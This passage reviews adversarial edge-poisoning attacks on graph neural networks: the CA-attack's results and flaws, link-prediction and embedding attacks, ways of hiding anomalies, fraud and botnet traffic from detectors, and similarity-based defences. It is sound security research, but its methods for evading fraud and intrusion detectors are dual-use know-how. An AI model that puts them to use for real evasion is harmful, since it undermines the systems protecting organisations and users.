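| Cora, 10% | 81.92 ± 0.22 | 66.96 ± 0.55 | 68.50 ± 0.29 | 56.30 ± 0.42 | 61.85 ± 1.18 | 60.84 ± 0.45 | 58.50 ± 0.73 |
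| Citeseer, 5% | 72.32 ± 0.24 | 71.49 ± 0.39 | 65.28 ± 0.43 | 62.58 ± 0.28 | 64.37 ± 1.07 | 64.76 ± 0.88 | 60.79 ± 0.51 |
| Citeseer, 10% | 71.59 ± 0.28 | 66.20 ± 0.30 | 56.93 ± 0.33 | 53.22 ± 0.30 | 52.17 ± 0.25 | 54.98 ± 1.29 | 53.28 ± 0.62 |
| PolBlogs, 5% | 86.54 ± 0.42 | 77.22 ± 0.34 | 78.68 ± 0.32 | 76.58 ± 0.46 | 83.71 ± 0.66 | 83.09 ± 0.92 | 83.24 ± 0.45 |
| PolBlogs, 10% | 80.71 ± 0.29 | 69.73 ± 0.44 | 70.43 ± 0.85 | 69.43 ± 0.22 | 79.45 ± 0.47 | 79.87 ± 1.02 | 76.99 ± 0.46 |

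On Cora and Citeseer, adding the CA weights to cross-entropy lowers accuracy by another 9 to 13 points. The weights improve the Carlini-Wagner loss less because, as Han also explains, that loss already avoids some of the waste.

The CA-attack's weights take almost no time to compute. On Cora, the attack with cross-entropy ran for 104 seconds, compared with 107 for plain Meta-Self and 84,534 for the certified-size weights. On Citeseer it was ten seconds slower than Meta-Self, and on PolBlogs it was two seconds faster.

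### Nodes lost per edge change

An accuracy drop is easier to judge when it is expressed as the number of additional misclassified nodes per edge change. On Cora, 90% of the 2,485 nodes are unlabelled, which makes 2,236. The CA-attack lowers accuracy by 17.63 points at the 5% rate, so it costs the GCN about 394 nodes. Dividing by 253 changes gives 1.56 nodes per change. The same calculation for the other attacks at 5% gives:

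| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Cross-entropy, certified size | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Cross-entropy, CA | 1.56 | 1.18 | 0.25 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Carlini-Wagner, CA | 1.32 | 1.37 | 0.16 |

These figures hold only if the accuracy covers all unlabelled nodes. If the experimenters had set aside a tenth of the graph for validation, as many others do, every figure would be a ninth lower.

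A rate above 1 means the average change causes more than one error. This is possible because each edge touches two nodes and because the victim model's altered weights affect nodes elsewhere in the graph.

On Cora, nearly all of the CA-attack's advantage over Meta-Self, the attack it improves on, comes from the first half of the larger budget. The first 253 changes make the GCN misclassify 394 more nodes, compared with 180 for Meta-Self. The next 253 add another 239, compared with 215. The CA-attack is only slightly more efficient in the second half, probably because it has already caused the GCN to misclassify the easy nodes.

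This is clearer on Citeseer, where the plain Carlini-Wagner loss lowers accuracy to 52.17% at the 10% rate, compared with 53.22% and 53.28% for the two versions of the CA-attack. At 5%, it was less effective than both. Weighting all correctly classified nodes equally seems to become an advantage once few easy nodes remain. Geisler and colleagues similarly found that, in attacks on trained models, the differences between losses became less significant at large budgets on undirected graphs.

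### Checking the claims

Han and colleagues write that the CA-attack consistently surpasses earlier methods, but the results on Citeseer at 10% and PolBlogs at 5% contradict this. In the PolBlogs case, certified-size weights with the Carlini-Wagner loss did slightly better than CA weights.

With cross-entropy, the gains on PolBlogs are only 0.64 points at 5% and 0.30 at 10%, and the confidence intervals overlap in both cases. This overlap doesn't prove that the differences are due to chance, and the gain at 5% slightly exceeds the combined uncertainty of 0.57, but it amounts to only about seven nodes. It is also unclear whether the ten seeds varied the whole attack or only the victim's training. If they varied only the training, the intervals would be too narrow.

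In the text, Han and colleagues wrongly claim a gain of 9.74 points over Meta-Self on Citeseer at 5%; their table gives 71.49 − 62.58 = 8.91. The other gains they quote match the table, although they call some percentage-point differences "relative".

A more serious problem is how Han and colleagues chose α and β. They used a grid search for the best attack performance but didn't specify how they measured it. If they used the victim's accuracy on the true labels, they relied on information that a grey-box attacker doesn't have. An attacker could instead tune the values on the surrogate and its pseudo-labels, but the attack might be weaker. For the certified-size weights, by contrast, Han and colleagues kept the settings from the original paper on those weights.

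Tuning could easily account for a gain of 0.6 points on PolBlogs. Lucky selection alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 9.6 points on Cora, given intervals of about half a point, and the same settings also worked on Citeseer. Still, neither the paper nor the thesis shows how accuracy varies with α and β. Neither includes a run with β = 0, which would show whether the size of the margin matters or a simple preference for correctly classified nodes would work as well.

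The settings for the Carlini-Wagner runs are uncertain. Han and colleagues write that they reused the cross-entropy values to save time and that better tuning could improve the results. Han repeats this in the thesis but also includes a settings table with α at 0 for negative margins. The paper and the thesis give identical accuracies.

Both accounts could be true if the loss is capped at zero for misclassified nodes, because those nodes would then have no gradient and their α would not matter. Han does describe the loss as zero on these nodes in one chapter, but earlier in that chapter reports that the loss produced large gradients on nodes with negative margins, and gives this as the reason for setting their weight to zero. Anyone reproducing these runs would have to test both versions.

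The comparison also omits the closest competitor, GraD, a loss by Liu and colleagues that addresses the same waste and needs no tuning. Han discusses GraD in the thesis and objects that it works only with cross-entropy, but doesn't test it. On Cora, the CA-attack also does best with cross-entropy, so this is a weak reason to leave GraD out.

### Whether the weights work as intended

Han and colleagues reason that a large gradient on a node leads the attack to change an edge at that node. A later paper, *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (Yoon, In and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the connection is less direct. It reports where several attacks made their changes on Citeseer at a 5% rate. Of Meta-Self's roughly 183 changes, an average of 177.5 joined or separated a labelled and an unlabelled node, 4.5 involved two labelled nodes, and only 0.5 involved two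 unlabelled nodes, although pairs of unlabelled nodes make up about 81% of all pairs. GraD had almost the same distribution, so changing the attack loss did not change the pattern.

Yoon and colleagues trace the pattern to the surrogate, which trains only on labelled nodes, so edges near those nodes have the largest effect on its weights. When they removed the training process from the gradient, the changes spread out but did less harm. This supports the idea that Meta-Self does harm mainly by corrupting what the model learns from the labelled nodes.

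They did not test the CA-attack, but it uses the same surrogate and training loss, so it probably has the same bias. If so, most of its edge changes don't go to particular vulnerable nodes. The weights in its loss would instead determine which unlabelled nodes the attack tries to harm when it corrupts the model's training. Small margins would still matter, since a slight shift in the model's parameters is enough to flip the predictions for nodes with small margins.

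Yoon and colleagues reduce the bias by adding a loss on the unlabelled nodes to the surrogate's training. This loss makes the surrogate's predictions for a node agree between the graph and a randomly altered copy. Their method lowered accuracy on Citeseer to 63.9%, compared with 65.9% for Meta-Self. Because it does not change the attack loss, an attacker could combine it with the CA weights.

There is some direct evidence that the CA weights reduce waste. In Han's plot of the margins on Cora after a 5% attack, fewer nodes are far past the boundary (margins between −1 and −0.8) under the CA-attack than under Meta-Self.

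It is less clear that attacking small margins first is the best policy. *EvA* (2025), which presents an attack based on evolutionary search, compares its solutions with those of PR-BCD at a 10% budget over ten seeds. Both attacks made most of their new connections to nodes with few links, but the evolutionary attack used more of its budget on nodes with high margins and high degrees, and found a better solution than PR-BCD. A rule based on each node's own margin ignores the combined effect of the changes, which a search over whole sets of changes can take into account.

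### Margins based on wrong labels

The attacker computes the margins of unlabelled nodes from pseudo-labels, some of which are wrong. If the surrogate is about as accurate as the GCN, roughly 340 of Cora's unlabelled nodes have a wrong pseudo-label. At the start of the attack, these nodes appear to be correctly classified and get the higher α, although flipping their predictions gains the attacker nothing and may even correct a mistake.

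The CA weights may increase this waste. A model's mistakes tend to be among its less confident predictions, so wrong pseudo-labels are probably more common at small positive margins, where the weight is highest. This could be another reason for the poor results on PolBlogs, where flipping a wrong prediction always corrects it.

Before the first edge change, the surrogate should agree with its own pseudo-labels on almost every node, so hardly any margins should be negative. Yet Han and colleagues plot margins on the clean Cora graph and discuss large gradients on nodes with negative margins. They probably used the true labels for this plot, which would be harmless in a diagnosis. Using them in the attack, however, would reveal which pseudo-labels are wrong, and the attack would no longer be grey-box. Han and colleagues state that the attacker can't see the true labels, but anyone who reruns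 the code should check which labels enter the weight.

Another weakness is that the pseudo-labels stay fixed while the margins change. Peng and Xu replace them with class probabilities from a second model, which they update slightly after every edge change. In their attack, turning this mechanism off raised the GCN's accuracy by 1.1 points on Cora, 3.9 on Citeseer and 4.4 on PolBlogs. The CA-attack might gain a similar amount from updating its pseudo-labels as the graph changes, but nobody appears to have tried it.

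### Transfer to other victim models

In the thesis, Han also trained a GAT and GraphSAGE on the poisoned graphs. The surrogate was still the linearised GCN, so these tests show how much of the damage depends on a close match between surrogate and victim. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a 5% rate.

| Attack | Cora, GAT | Cora, GraphSAGE | Citeseer, GAT | Citeseer, GraphSAGE | PolBlogs, GAT | PolBlogs, GraphSAGE |
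|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.54 | 83.21 | 74.11 | 73.28 | 94.19 | 93.73 |
| DICE | 82.62 | 81.51 | 73.75 | 72.61 | 87.63 | 83.81 |
| Cross-entropy | 80.24 | 77.93 | 72.80 | 71.31 | 87.26 | 83.26 |
| Cross-entropy, CA | 76.65 | 72.55 | 68.75 | 65.23 | 86.48 | 82.11 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 78.06 | 74.20 | 68.89 | 65.40 | 89.82 | 86.96 |
| Carlini-Wagner, CA | 76.38 | 71.69 | 66.72 | 62.14 | 90.88 | 87.45 |

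With cross-entropy, the CA weights help in all six cases. The gain on PolBlogs is still only about a point. On Cora, the gain falls from 9.6 points against the GCN to 3.6 against the GAT and 5.4 against GraphSAGE. On Citeseer, it falls from 8.9 to 4.1 and 6.1. The uncertainty is also much larger, for example ± 3.6 for Meta-Self and ± 2.7 for the CA-attack against the GAT on Cora. The intervals are clearly separated only for GraphSAGE on Cora and Citeseer.

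On PolBlogs, the CA-attack with cross-entropy is less than two points stronger than DICE against either model, and combining its weights with the Carlini-Wagner loss makes the attack slightly weaker than that loss alone. In another slip in the text of the thesis, Han gives the CA-attack's lead over certified-size weights with GraphSAGE on Citeseer as 3.09 points, but the figure in the table is 3.86.

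GraD's gains also shrink when the victim is a GAT instead of a GCN. Peng and Xu found that its lead over Meta-Self fell from 5.7 points to 1.0 on Cora and from 7.9 to 1.5 on Citeseer. They also found that GraD's errors mostly have a confidence between 0.4 and 0.7, so they lie close to the decision boundary and are easy to reverse. The CA-attack cuts a node's weight by a factor of 4.5 as soon as the surrogate misclassifies it, so it may leave errors just as close to the boundary, which a different victim model could avoid.

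### The missing bounds

In the abstract of the thesis, Han announces theoretical bounds on the minimum number of edge changes needed for a given loss of accuracy. The thesis contains no such bounds. Its theoretical section shows that the weight multiplies a node's gradient, and it derives the slope of the weight:

dw/dφ = −2βφw.

The slope shows that the weight falls as a node moves away from the boundary, but it doesn't show how many changes an attacker needs. Near the boundary, the exponential shrinks small differences between margins, because its slope there is close to zero. With β = 1, the weights at margins of 0.1 and 0.2 differ by only 3%. This contradicts Han's further claim that the exponential magnifies small differences.

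Han acknowledges that the weights work only with gradient-based attacks and that the attack still wastes some of its budget because linked nodes influence one another.

### Later comparisons

Three later studies reran Metattack on some of the same graphs. None of them included the CA-attack, but their results can show whether the baseline in the original experiments was unusually weak. It was not on Cora, where Meta-Self at a 5% rate lowered the GCN's accuracy by 8.1 points in the runs of Han and colleagues, 6.7 in those of Yoon and colleagues, and 7.5 in those of Peng and Xu. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction* (2024) reports a drop of 9.6 points with Metattack at 5% and 12.8 at 10%, compared with 17.7 at 10% for Han and colleagues. The results on PolBlogs were also similar, with drops between 17.7 and 18.4 points in the three studies that used it.

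On Citeseer, by contrast, Meta-Self lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points in Han and colleagues' experiments and 3.8 in Peng and Xu's, but by 8.0 in Yoon and colleagues'. Against a baseline as strong as Yoon and colleagues', the CA-attack's gain on Citeseer might be closer to three points than nine.

GraD's record is a reason to be cautious about gains measured only by a loss's inventors. The table shows how many points each loss gained over Meta-Self against a GCN at a 5% rate.

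| Attack loss | Measured by | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA | Han and colleagues | 9.6 | 8.9 | 0.6 |
| GraD | Liu and colleagues | 4.4 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| GraD | Peng and Xu | 5.7 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| GraD | Yoon and colleagues | 0.1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

One group confirmed GraD's advantage on the citation graphs and the other found none, although both used the official code. Differences in the data split or in how the victim model was trained may explain the disagreement. The CA-attack's gain on Cora is larger than any of these gains, but it comes from only one set of experiments.

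A rerun should therefore test the CA-attack and GraD on the same splits, with α and β chosen on the surrogate rather than on the test labels. It should also include a version with β = 0, and the write-up should specify whether the margins are in logits or probabilities. Someone testing a model now can run the CA weights alongside plain Meta-Self, the Carlini-Wagner loss and GraD, since the weights need little extra compute. The lowest accuracy among the four is a better estimate of the model's weakness than any single result.

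## Attacks on link prediction, node embeddings and anomaly detection

Besides classifying nodes, graph models can predict missing links, turn each node into a short vector for later use, or flag suspicious nodes. An attacker can harm all of these tasks by changing edges, but each task has its own measure of damage, and an attack loss that suits one measure may not suit another.

### Link prediction and AUC

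A link-prediction model looks for pairs of nodes whose link is missing from the data or likely to form later. Recommendation systems work this way. One common model, the graph autoencoder (GAE), uses a two-layer GCN to compute a vector zᵢ for each node i. The score of a pair is

sᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−zᵢ·zⱼ)),

and the model predicts a link if the score exceeds 0.5. It trains by minimising cross-entropy over node pairs, often with extra weight on the linked pairs because they are so rare. Cora has about 600 unlinked pairs for every link.

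Researchers usually measure the result by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen linked pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unlinked pair. A perfect model has an AUC of 1 (or 100%), and random guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose three linked pairs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three unlinked pairs score 0.48, 0.3 and 0.1. The linked pair scores higher in eight of the nine comparisons, so the AUC is 0.89. With a threshold of 0.5, the model makes one error, on the link at 0.4. If an attacker lowers the 0.6 to 0.45, the model makes a second error and the AUC drops to 0.78. If he instead lowers the 0.4 to 0.05, the number of errors stays the same, but the AUC drops further, to 0.67. The argument against attacking items that the model already gets wrong therefore holds for accuracy but not for AUC.

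A high AUC can also make a link predictor look better than it is. On Cora, an AUC of 0.91 means that, on average, about 270,000 unlinked pairs score higher than a true link.

### The iterative gradient attack

*Link Prediction Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2018) presents an iterative gradient attack (IGA) designed to hide a single link from the predictor.

1. Train a GAE on the original graph.
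2. Compute the cross-entropy for the target link alone, and differentiate it with respect to every entry of A.
3. Average the derivatives for (i, j) and (j, i), since the graph is undirected.
4. Change the pair with the largest derivative, skipping any pair for which the sign would require adding an existing link or deleting a missing one.
5. Return to step 2 with the new graph until the budget runs out.

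The GAE trains only once, so the derivative leaves out an edge's effect on the learned weights, and that effect accounts for most of Metattack's strength. The budget is the target link's degree, meaning the number of other links at its two ends. The table shows the percentage of target links that each attack hid from the GAE.

| Network | IGA | IGA, changes at one end only | One gradient, no iteration | DICE |
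|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors | 56.2 | 23.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Yeast proteins | 69.5 | 32.2 | 37.0 | 2.0 |
| Facebook friends | 52.8 | 22.7 | 15.1 | 0.3 |

These budgets are large. On the yeast network, links have an average degree of 59, and IGA made an average of 47 changes per target, with each failed attack counted as using the full budget. An attacker who replaces most of the links around a pair may change what a good model ought to predict.

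The attack was least effective against the GAE, even though it used the GAE's gradients. The same changes hid every target link on all three networks from a predictor that counts common neighbours. Chen and colleagues conclude that the older methods are less robust, but the comparison is uneven because they evaluated those methods on all unlinked pairs and the GAE on a small sample. A true link is easier to hide when it has to rank near the top of millions of pairs. On the clean yeast network, counting common neighbours had an accuracy of only 15.8%, compared with 97.3% for the GAE.

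### Weighting links by their margins

Han's thesis turns IGA into MetaLinkAttack, an attack on link prediction across the whole graph. MetaLinkAttack sums the loss over many links and gives each link the same kind of margin-based weight that the CA-attack gives to nodes. The preference for correctly predicted links is 3.6 to 1. The table shows the AUC of a GAE in per cent.

| Graph | No attack | IGA, 5% | MetaLinkAttack, 5% | IGA, 10% | MetaLinkAttack, 10% |
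|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.20 | 85.88 | 79.45 | 79.97 | 69.30 |
| Citeseer | 88.32 | 83.69 | 74.55 | 77.20 | 71.56 |
| Cora-ML | 89.44 | 83.34 | 76.58 | 78.75 | 68.66 |

On all three graphs, MetaLinkAttack did more harm with 5% of the edges than IGA did with 10%. The 95% confidence intervals are at most ± 0.37 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Whether the weights caused the improvement is less certain. Han argues that IGA wastes changes on links the model already misclassifies, but such changes can still lower AUC. The weights might help for another reason. For example, links near the threshold may have scores close to those of many unlinked pairs, so a small drop in their scores would rank them below many of those pairs.

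The two attacks also seem to differ in more than their weights. Han describes MetaLinkAttack as using meta-gradients and recomputing the node vectors after every change, whereas the original IGA trains once. A run with meta-gradients and equal weights would separate the two effects, but the thesis doesn't include one. The surrogate and the victim are both GAEs, so the results don't measure transfer to other predictors.

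Later work continues to use gradient-based attacks. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) also uses meta-learning to poison link predictors. *IGA-LWP* (2026) extends IGA to models that predict the strength of a link, such as how often two people communicate. It reports that the altered graphs also substantially degrade other predictors.

### Poisoning random walks

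Many systems compute an embedding, a short vector for each node, and use it for several tasks. DeepWalk computes embeddings without a GNN, node features or labels. It takes many short random walks through the graph, treats them like sentences, and gives similar vectors to nodes that often appear close together in these walks.

Embeddings built from random walks are still vulnerable because the edges determine the walks. In the four-paper example from the first section, paper 2 has links to papers 1, 3 and 4. A two-step walk from paper 1 must go through paper 2, so it ends at paper 4 with probability 1/3. After someone links papers 1 and 3, half of the walks from paper 1 go to paper 3 first, and the probability of ending at paper 4 drops to 1/6. Papers 1 and 4 now appear together less often, even though paper 4's links haven't changed.

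Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, had to find a way around the sampling of walks, which blocks ordinary gradients. They used an earlier result that DeepWalk is, under certain assumptions, equivalent to factorising the matrix log(max(M, 1)), where

M = (vol(A)/(Tb)) · (P + P² + … + Pᵀ) · D⁻¹.

P holds the probabilities of moving from one node to another in one step, D holds the node degrees on its diagonal, and vol(A) is the sum of all entries of A. T is the largest distance within a walk at which two nodes count as close (here an exponent, not a transpose), and b is a training setting. An embedding with K dimensions keeps the K largest singular values of the matrix, and its loss is

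√(σ²_{K+1} + σ²_{K+2} + …),

the part that K dimensions cannot capture. The attacker tries to raise this loss. Because the formula already assumes the best embedding for each graph, he no longer has to simulate training, and the two nested optimisations become one.

Recomputing the singular values for every possible edge change would take too long. Bojchevski and Günnemann instead estimate them from the solutions of Au = λDu. When someone adds a link between i and j, each λ changes by about

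2uᵢuⱼ − λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²),

and deleting a link reverses the sign. For λ = 0.9, a new link between nodes with the entries 0.1 and −0.1 lowers λ by 0.038, while one between two nodes with the entry 0.1 raises it by only 0.002. The attack scores the existing edges and 20,000 randomly chosen unlinked pairs in this way, then takes the best ones. The estimate leaves out the logarithm, but its correlation with the true loss was 0.90 in a test with 32 dimensions. A simpler gradient method reached only 0.11.

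On PolBlogs, adding 6% more edges lowered the performance of a classifier trained on the embeddings by more than 23%, while deleting edges did less harm. To test whether the attack transfers to other models, Bojchevski and Günnemann deleted the edges with the highest scores and trained other models on the modified graph. The table shows the change in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, in per cent. Their "Cora" has 2,810 nodes, so it is the graph that other papers call Cora-ML.

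| Graph and edges deleted | DeepWalk | node2vec | Label propagation | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, 250 (3.1%) | −3.97 | −2.04 | −5.78 | −3.34 |
| Cora-ML, 500 (6.3%) | −4.71 | −3.48 | −8.95 | −2.33 |
| Citeseer, 250 (6.8%) | −5.73 | −6.45 | −4.99 | −2.21 |
| Citeseer, 500 (13.6%) | −11.47 | −10.24 | −6.27 | −8.61 |

The attack transfers well to node2vec, which also relies on random walks, but the evidence that it transfers to the GCN is weaker. On Cora-ML, deleting twice as many edges did less harm, and at 250 deletions a simple baseline that deletes central edges did more damage than the attack, lowering F1 by 6.33%. Transfer in the other direction is just as uneven, since Metattack severely degraded DeepWalk on PolBlogs but not on Citeseer.

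A separate version of the attack targets link prediction. It is not allowed to change the test pairs, a sensible rule that Han does not state for MetaLinkAttack. The measure is average precision. To compute it, the test pairs are ranked by score, the share of true links among the pairs ranked at or above each true link is calculated, and these shares are averaged. Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking than AUC does. On Cora-ML, changing around 12.5% of the edges lowered average precision by almost 10%. *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018) also attacks link prediction through DeepWalk and a similar method called LINE, using projected gradient descent.

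### Hiding anomalies

An anomaly detector scores every node, and an analyst usually has time to check only those with the highest scores. Recall among the top k, or Rec@K, is the share of all true anomalies that are in the k highest-scoring nodes. If 51 of a test set's 68 anomalies are in the top k, recall is 75%. The measure ignores the order within the top k. Even a perfect detector can't reach 100% if k is smaller than the number of anomalies, so a result is hard to interpret without k, which Han does not give.

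MetaAD, Han's attack on anomaly detectors, adapts Nettack. It takes a set of anomalous nodes and looks for edge changes that make the detector rate them as normal, again with more weight on nodes with small margins. The surrogate and the victim are both graph isomorphism networks, GNNs that add up the neighbours' representations instead of averaging them. To reduce recall to zero, MetaAD needed 88 changes on Cora, 111 on Citeseer and 170 on DBLP, another citation network, compared with 97, 120 and 178 for Nettack. That is only 4% to 9% fewer changes, and Han gives no uncertainty for these counts.

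MetaAD is a targeted attack because it aims only to protect chosen nodes from detection. Its success therefore can't be compared with the drop in accuracy caused by an untargeted attack.

The anomalies are also artificial. Han picked 15 random nodes, linked them all to one another, and repeated this until 5% of the graph was anomalous. On Cora, that makes nine groups with 945 internal links in total, equal to 17% of the original number of links. Every member has at least 14 links, while an average paper has four, an obvious pattern that real fraudsters would avoid.

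Finding these groups doesn't require a GNN. OddBall, an older detector, counts the nodes N and the edges E in the small graph formed by a node and its neighbours. In most networks, E grows roughly as a power of N, so OddBall fits a line to the logarithms and flags nodes far from it. With E* as the value on the fitted line, the anomaly score is

max(E, E*)/min(E, E*) · ln(|E − E*| + 1).

A member of an isolated, fully connected group of 15 has N = 15 and E = 105. If the fitted law were E* = N^1.3, the expected number of edges would be about 34 and the score about 13.3, compared with zero for a node on the fitted line.

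*BinarizedAttack* (Zhu, Lai et al., 2021) poisons OddBall to hide chosen nodes. The attacker tampers with data collection, so he can add or delete any edge, up to a limit. This is a true poisoning attack, even though the model is only a regression, because each change moves the fitted line as well as altering the node's counts. To choose the edges, the method keeps a binary value for each pair of nodes to compute the score and a continuous one for the gradient step, which avoids scoring graphs with fractional edges. Zhu and colleagues report that the changes also work against two other detectors that the attacker did not know.

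### Fraud and intrusion detectors

No published study seems to have poisoned a GNN detector on real fraud data. The closest studies either simulate the fraud or do not interfere with the detector's training. *Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* (2024) tests poisoning on two new datasets that imitate e-commerce fraud, but it studies robust GNNs in general, not anomaly detectors.

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) studies attackers who add nodes to a graph after training to hide several fraudsters at once. It uses three fraud datasets, GossipCop-S, YelpChi and LifeIns. The paper rejects poisoning as impractical because training sets are huge and the victim would have to retrain on the altered graph. Zhu and colleagues instead consider poisoning the natural setting for anomaly detection. Both views can be right, depending on the detector. A detector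 like OddBall fits its model to the same graph it checks for anomalies, so any change to the graph alters the model. A detector that is trained on past data and then stays fixed is vulnerable only to evasion until its owner retrains it on data that the fraudsters have influenced.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026), a study of money laundering, also tests evasion by attacking trained models with PR-BCD. Its synthetic benchmark uses separate graphs for training and testing, each with 8,192 accounts and roughly 49,000 transactions, so changes to the test graph can't affect what the model learned.

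Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, describe a more realistic attacker, who has taken over a host inside a company network and wants to hide its malicious traffic. The attacker can't see the training data or the detector's predictions. The attack happens only after training, so it is evasion, not poisoning. The detector treats network endpoints as nodes and traffic flows as edges, and classifies the edges. The evaluation uses the detection rate, which is the share of malicious flows that the detector flags.

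The attacker can send harmless traffic to random hosts, send more malicious traffic, or add new nodes. Harmless traffic did the most damage in nearly all cases, even though Galli and colleagues never added more than 20 flows. Beyond a certain amount, extra malicious traffic often made detection easier again because it formed a recognisable pattern. New nodes mattered only above 100, but the next number tested was 1,000, so the threshold could be anywhere in between.

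The damage was greatest for a botnet called Menti. The detector found all of its flows on the clean graph but an average of only 2.7% when attacked with harmless traffic. Galli and colleagues raised this average to 92.6% by continuing the training with copies of harmless flows that they had rerouted between nodes with few links. These training examples closely resemble the attack, so the gain might be smaller against a different one.

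### What carries over between tasks

The same basic method works for all of these tasks. If an attacker has a differentiable model, or a differentiable approximation of one, he can compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the edges. The resulting attack can often fool other models too.

Poorly connected targets are easier to attack in other tasks too. In one test by Chen and colleagues on the co-author network, three changes hid 68% of the links with a degree of 2 or 3, but only about 10% of those with a degree above 30. Bojchevski and Günnemann also found that nodes with few links were easier to misclassify.

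*GraphAttacker* (2021) compares attacks that may alter any link with attacks that may alter only links at the target. In link prediction, the unrestricted attacks usually succeeded more often, which was not the case in node classification. The paper suggests that adding links at the target link's two ends may not be enough to mask the influence of the other links around it.

Whether adding or deleting edges does more damage also varies. Metattack mostly adds edges, and additions also did more harm than deletions to the DeepWalk embeddings of PolBlogs. But when Bojchevski and Günnemann attacked link prediction on Cora-ML, deletions worked better. An attacker who reuses a rule from node classification, such as linking nodes of different classes, may therefore underestimate how vulnerable a link predictor is.

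## Choosing a defence against changed edges

Someone who trains a GNN on a graph that an attacker may have altered can clean the graph first, change the training procedure, or choose a model that gives suspicious neighbours less influence. RisKeeper acts earlier, by raising the cost of changing chosen edges. Most defences treat an edge between nodes with very different features as suspect, because attackers on homophilous graphs mostly add such edges, as Jin and colleagues found for Metattack.

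The reliability of this clue depends on the quality of the node features, and an attacker who expects the defence can avoid leaving it. In nearly all the tests below, the attacker did not expect the defence, so the results are closer to a best case than a worst case.

### Cutting edges between dissimilar nodes

GCN-Jaccard, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares the two ends of every edge before training and deletes the edge if they have too little in common. For nodes with word features, the Jaccard similarity is

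J = (number of words in both papers) / (number of words in at least one).

Suppose papers A, B and C each contain 20 words from the vocabulary. A and B share eight of them, so J = 8/(20 + 20 − 8) = 0.25. A and C share one, so J = 1/39 ≈ 0.026. With a threshold of 0.05, the filter keeps the edge between A and B and removes the one between A and C. If the features are not binary, cosine similarity can replace J.

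The filter can't distinguish a false edge from an unusual one. In the four-paper example from the first section, the attacker's link between papers 1 and 3 has J = 1/2, because both contain "neuron". The original link between papers 2 and 3 has J = 0. The filter therefore keeps the false link and removes the original one. The example's two-word vocabulary exaggerates the problem.

On a graph without homophily, the filter routinely removes true edges. In the benchmark graphs Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, the nodes are university web pages, in classes such as course, student and faculty. A course page with the words "homework", "exam", "lecture" and "room" might link to its teacher's page, with the words "professor", "research", "publications" and "office". The pages share no words, so the filter would remove the true edge between them.

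Attacks also differ on such graphs. *GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that they tend to add edges between similar nodes, and a similarity filter keeps those edges. The paper tested several defences against Xu and colleagues' min-max attack, which was not designed to defeat any of them specifically. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the clean graph and after the attack changed 25% of the edges. GCN-SVD is the low-rank method described below.

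| Graph | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.3 → 73.9 | 83.7 → 74.2 | 82.7 → 74.1 |
| Citeseer | 72.3 → 67.7 | 72.7 → 68.2 | 73.9 → 68.8 |
| PubMed | 85.9 → 62.5 | 86.1 → 62.7 | 85.7 → 62.9 |
| Amazon Photo | 86.7 → 64.5 | 89.4 → 70.3 | 90.7 → 70.4 |
| Cornell | 34.2 → 30.1 | 43.5 → 34.9 | 35.4 → 31.1 |
| Texas | 46.4 → 41.6 | 55.0 → 44.9 | 49.4 → 41.7 |

GCN-Jaccard does not reduce clean accuracy here, but it gives almost no protection on the citation graphs. On Cornell and Texas, it raises clean accuracy by about nine points, because averaging over neighbours from other classes harms a GCN even without an attacker. Under attack, it loses twice as many points there as the plain GCN, as one would expect if it keeps most of the attacker's edges. Both graphs have only 183 nodes, so a few nodes can shift these figures noticeably.

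The attack in this test was unusually weak. At the standard 5% budget, it lowered the plain GCN's accuracy on Cora by only 0.7 points, compared with 12.6 in Xu and colleagues' own experiments. A drop that small leaves little room to measure how much a defence helps.

The filter takes little compute because it checks only existing edges, but it needs informative node features. PolBlogs has no node features, and the usual substitute gives each node a unique one. Every pair then has J = 0, so the filter would delete every edge. An attacker who knows the threshold can also choose pairs with J just above it. If A and C shared three words instead of one, J would be 0.081 and the edge would survive.

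### Keeping only the main pattern of the graph

GCN-SVD, which Entezari and colleagues proposed in 2020, ignores the features. It decomposes the adjacency matrix into patterns of decreasing strength, each with a singular value that measures its strength, and keeps only the r strongest:

A ≈ UᵣΣᵣVᵣᵀ.

The method assumes that genuine links form a few broad patterns, such as communities, and that false links add weak patterns on top.

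For example, suppose a graph has two groups of three papers, and every paper links to itself and to the other two in its group. The matrix has two non-zero singular values, both equal to 3. After an attacker links a paper in one group to a paper in the other, the non-zero singular values are 3.41, 2.73, 0.73 and 0.59. Keeping only the two largest lowers the weight of the false edge from 1 to 0.56, while the true edges between different papers keep weights of 0.97 to 1.00.

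The approximation weakens the false edge but doesn't remove it, and it adds new ones. In the example, four pairs of papers that never had a link get a weight of 0.21, and another four get −0.11. On a real graph, almost every pair gets some weight, so the matrix is no longer sparse and takes too much memory if the graph is large. A program can avoid storing the full matrix by keeping its three factors separate and multiplying by each in turn.

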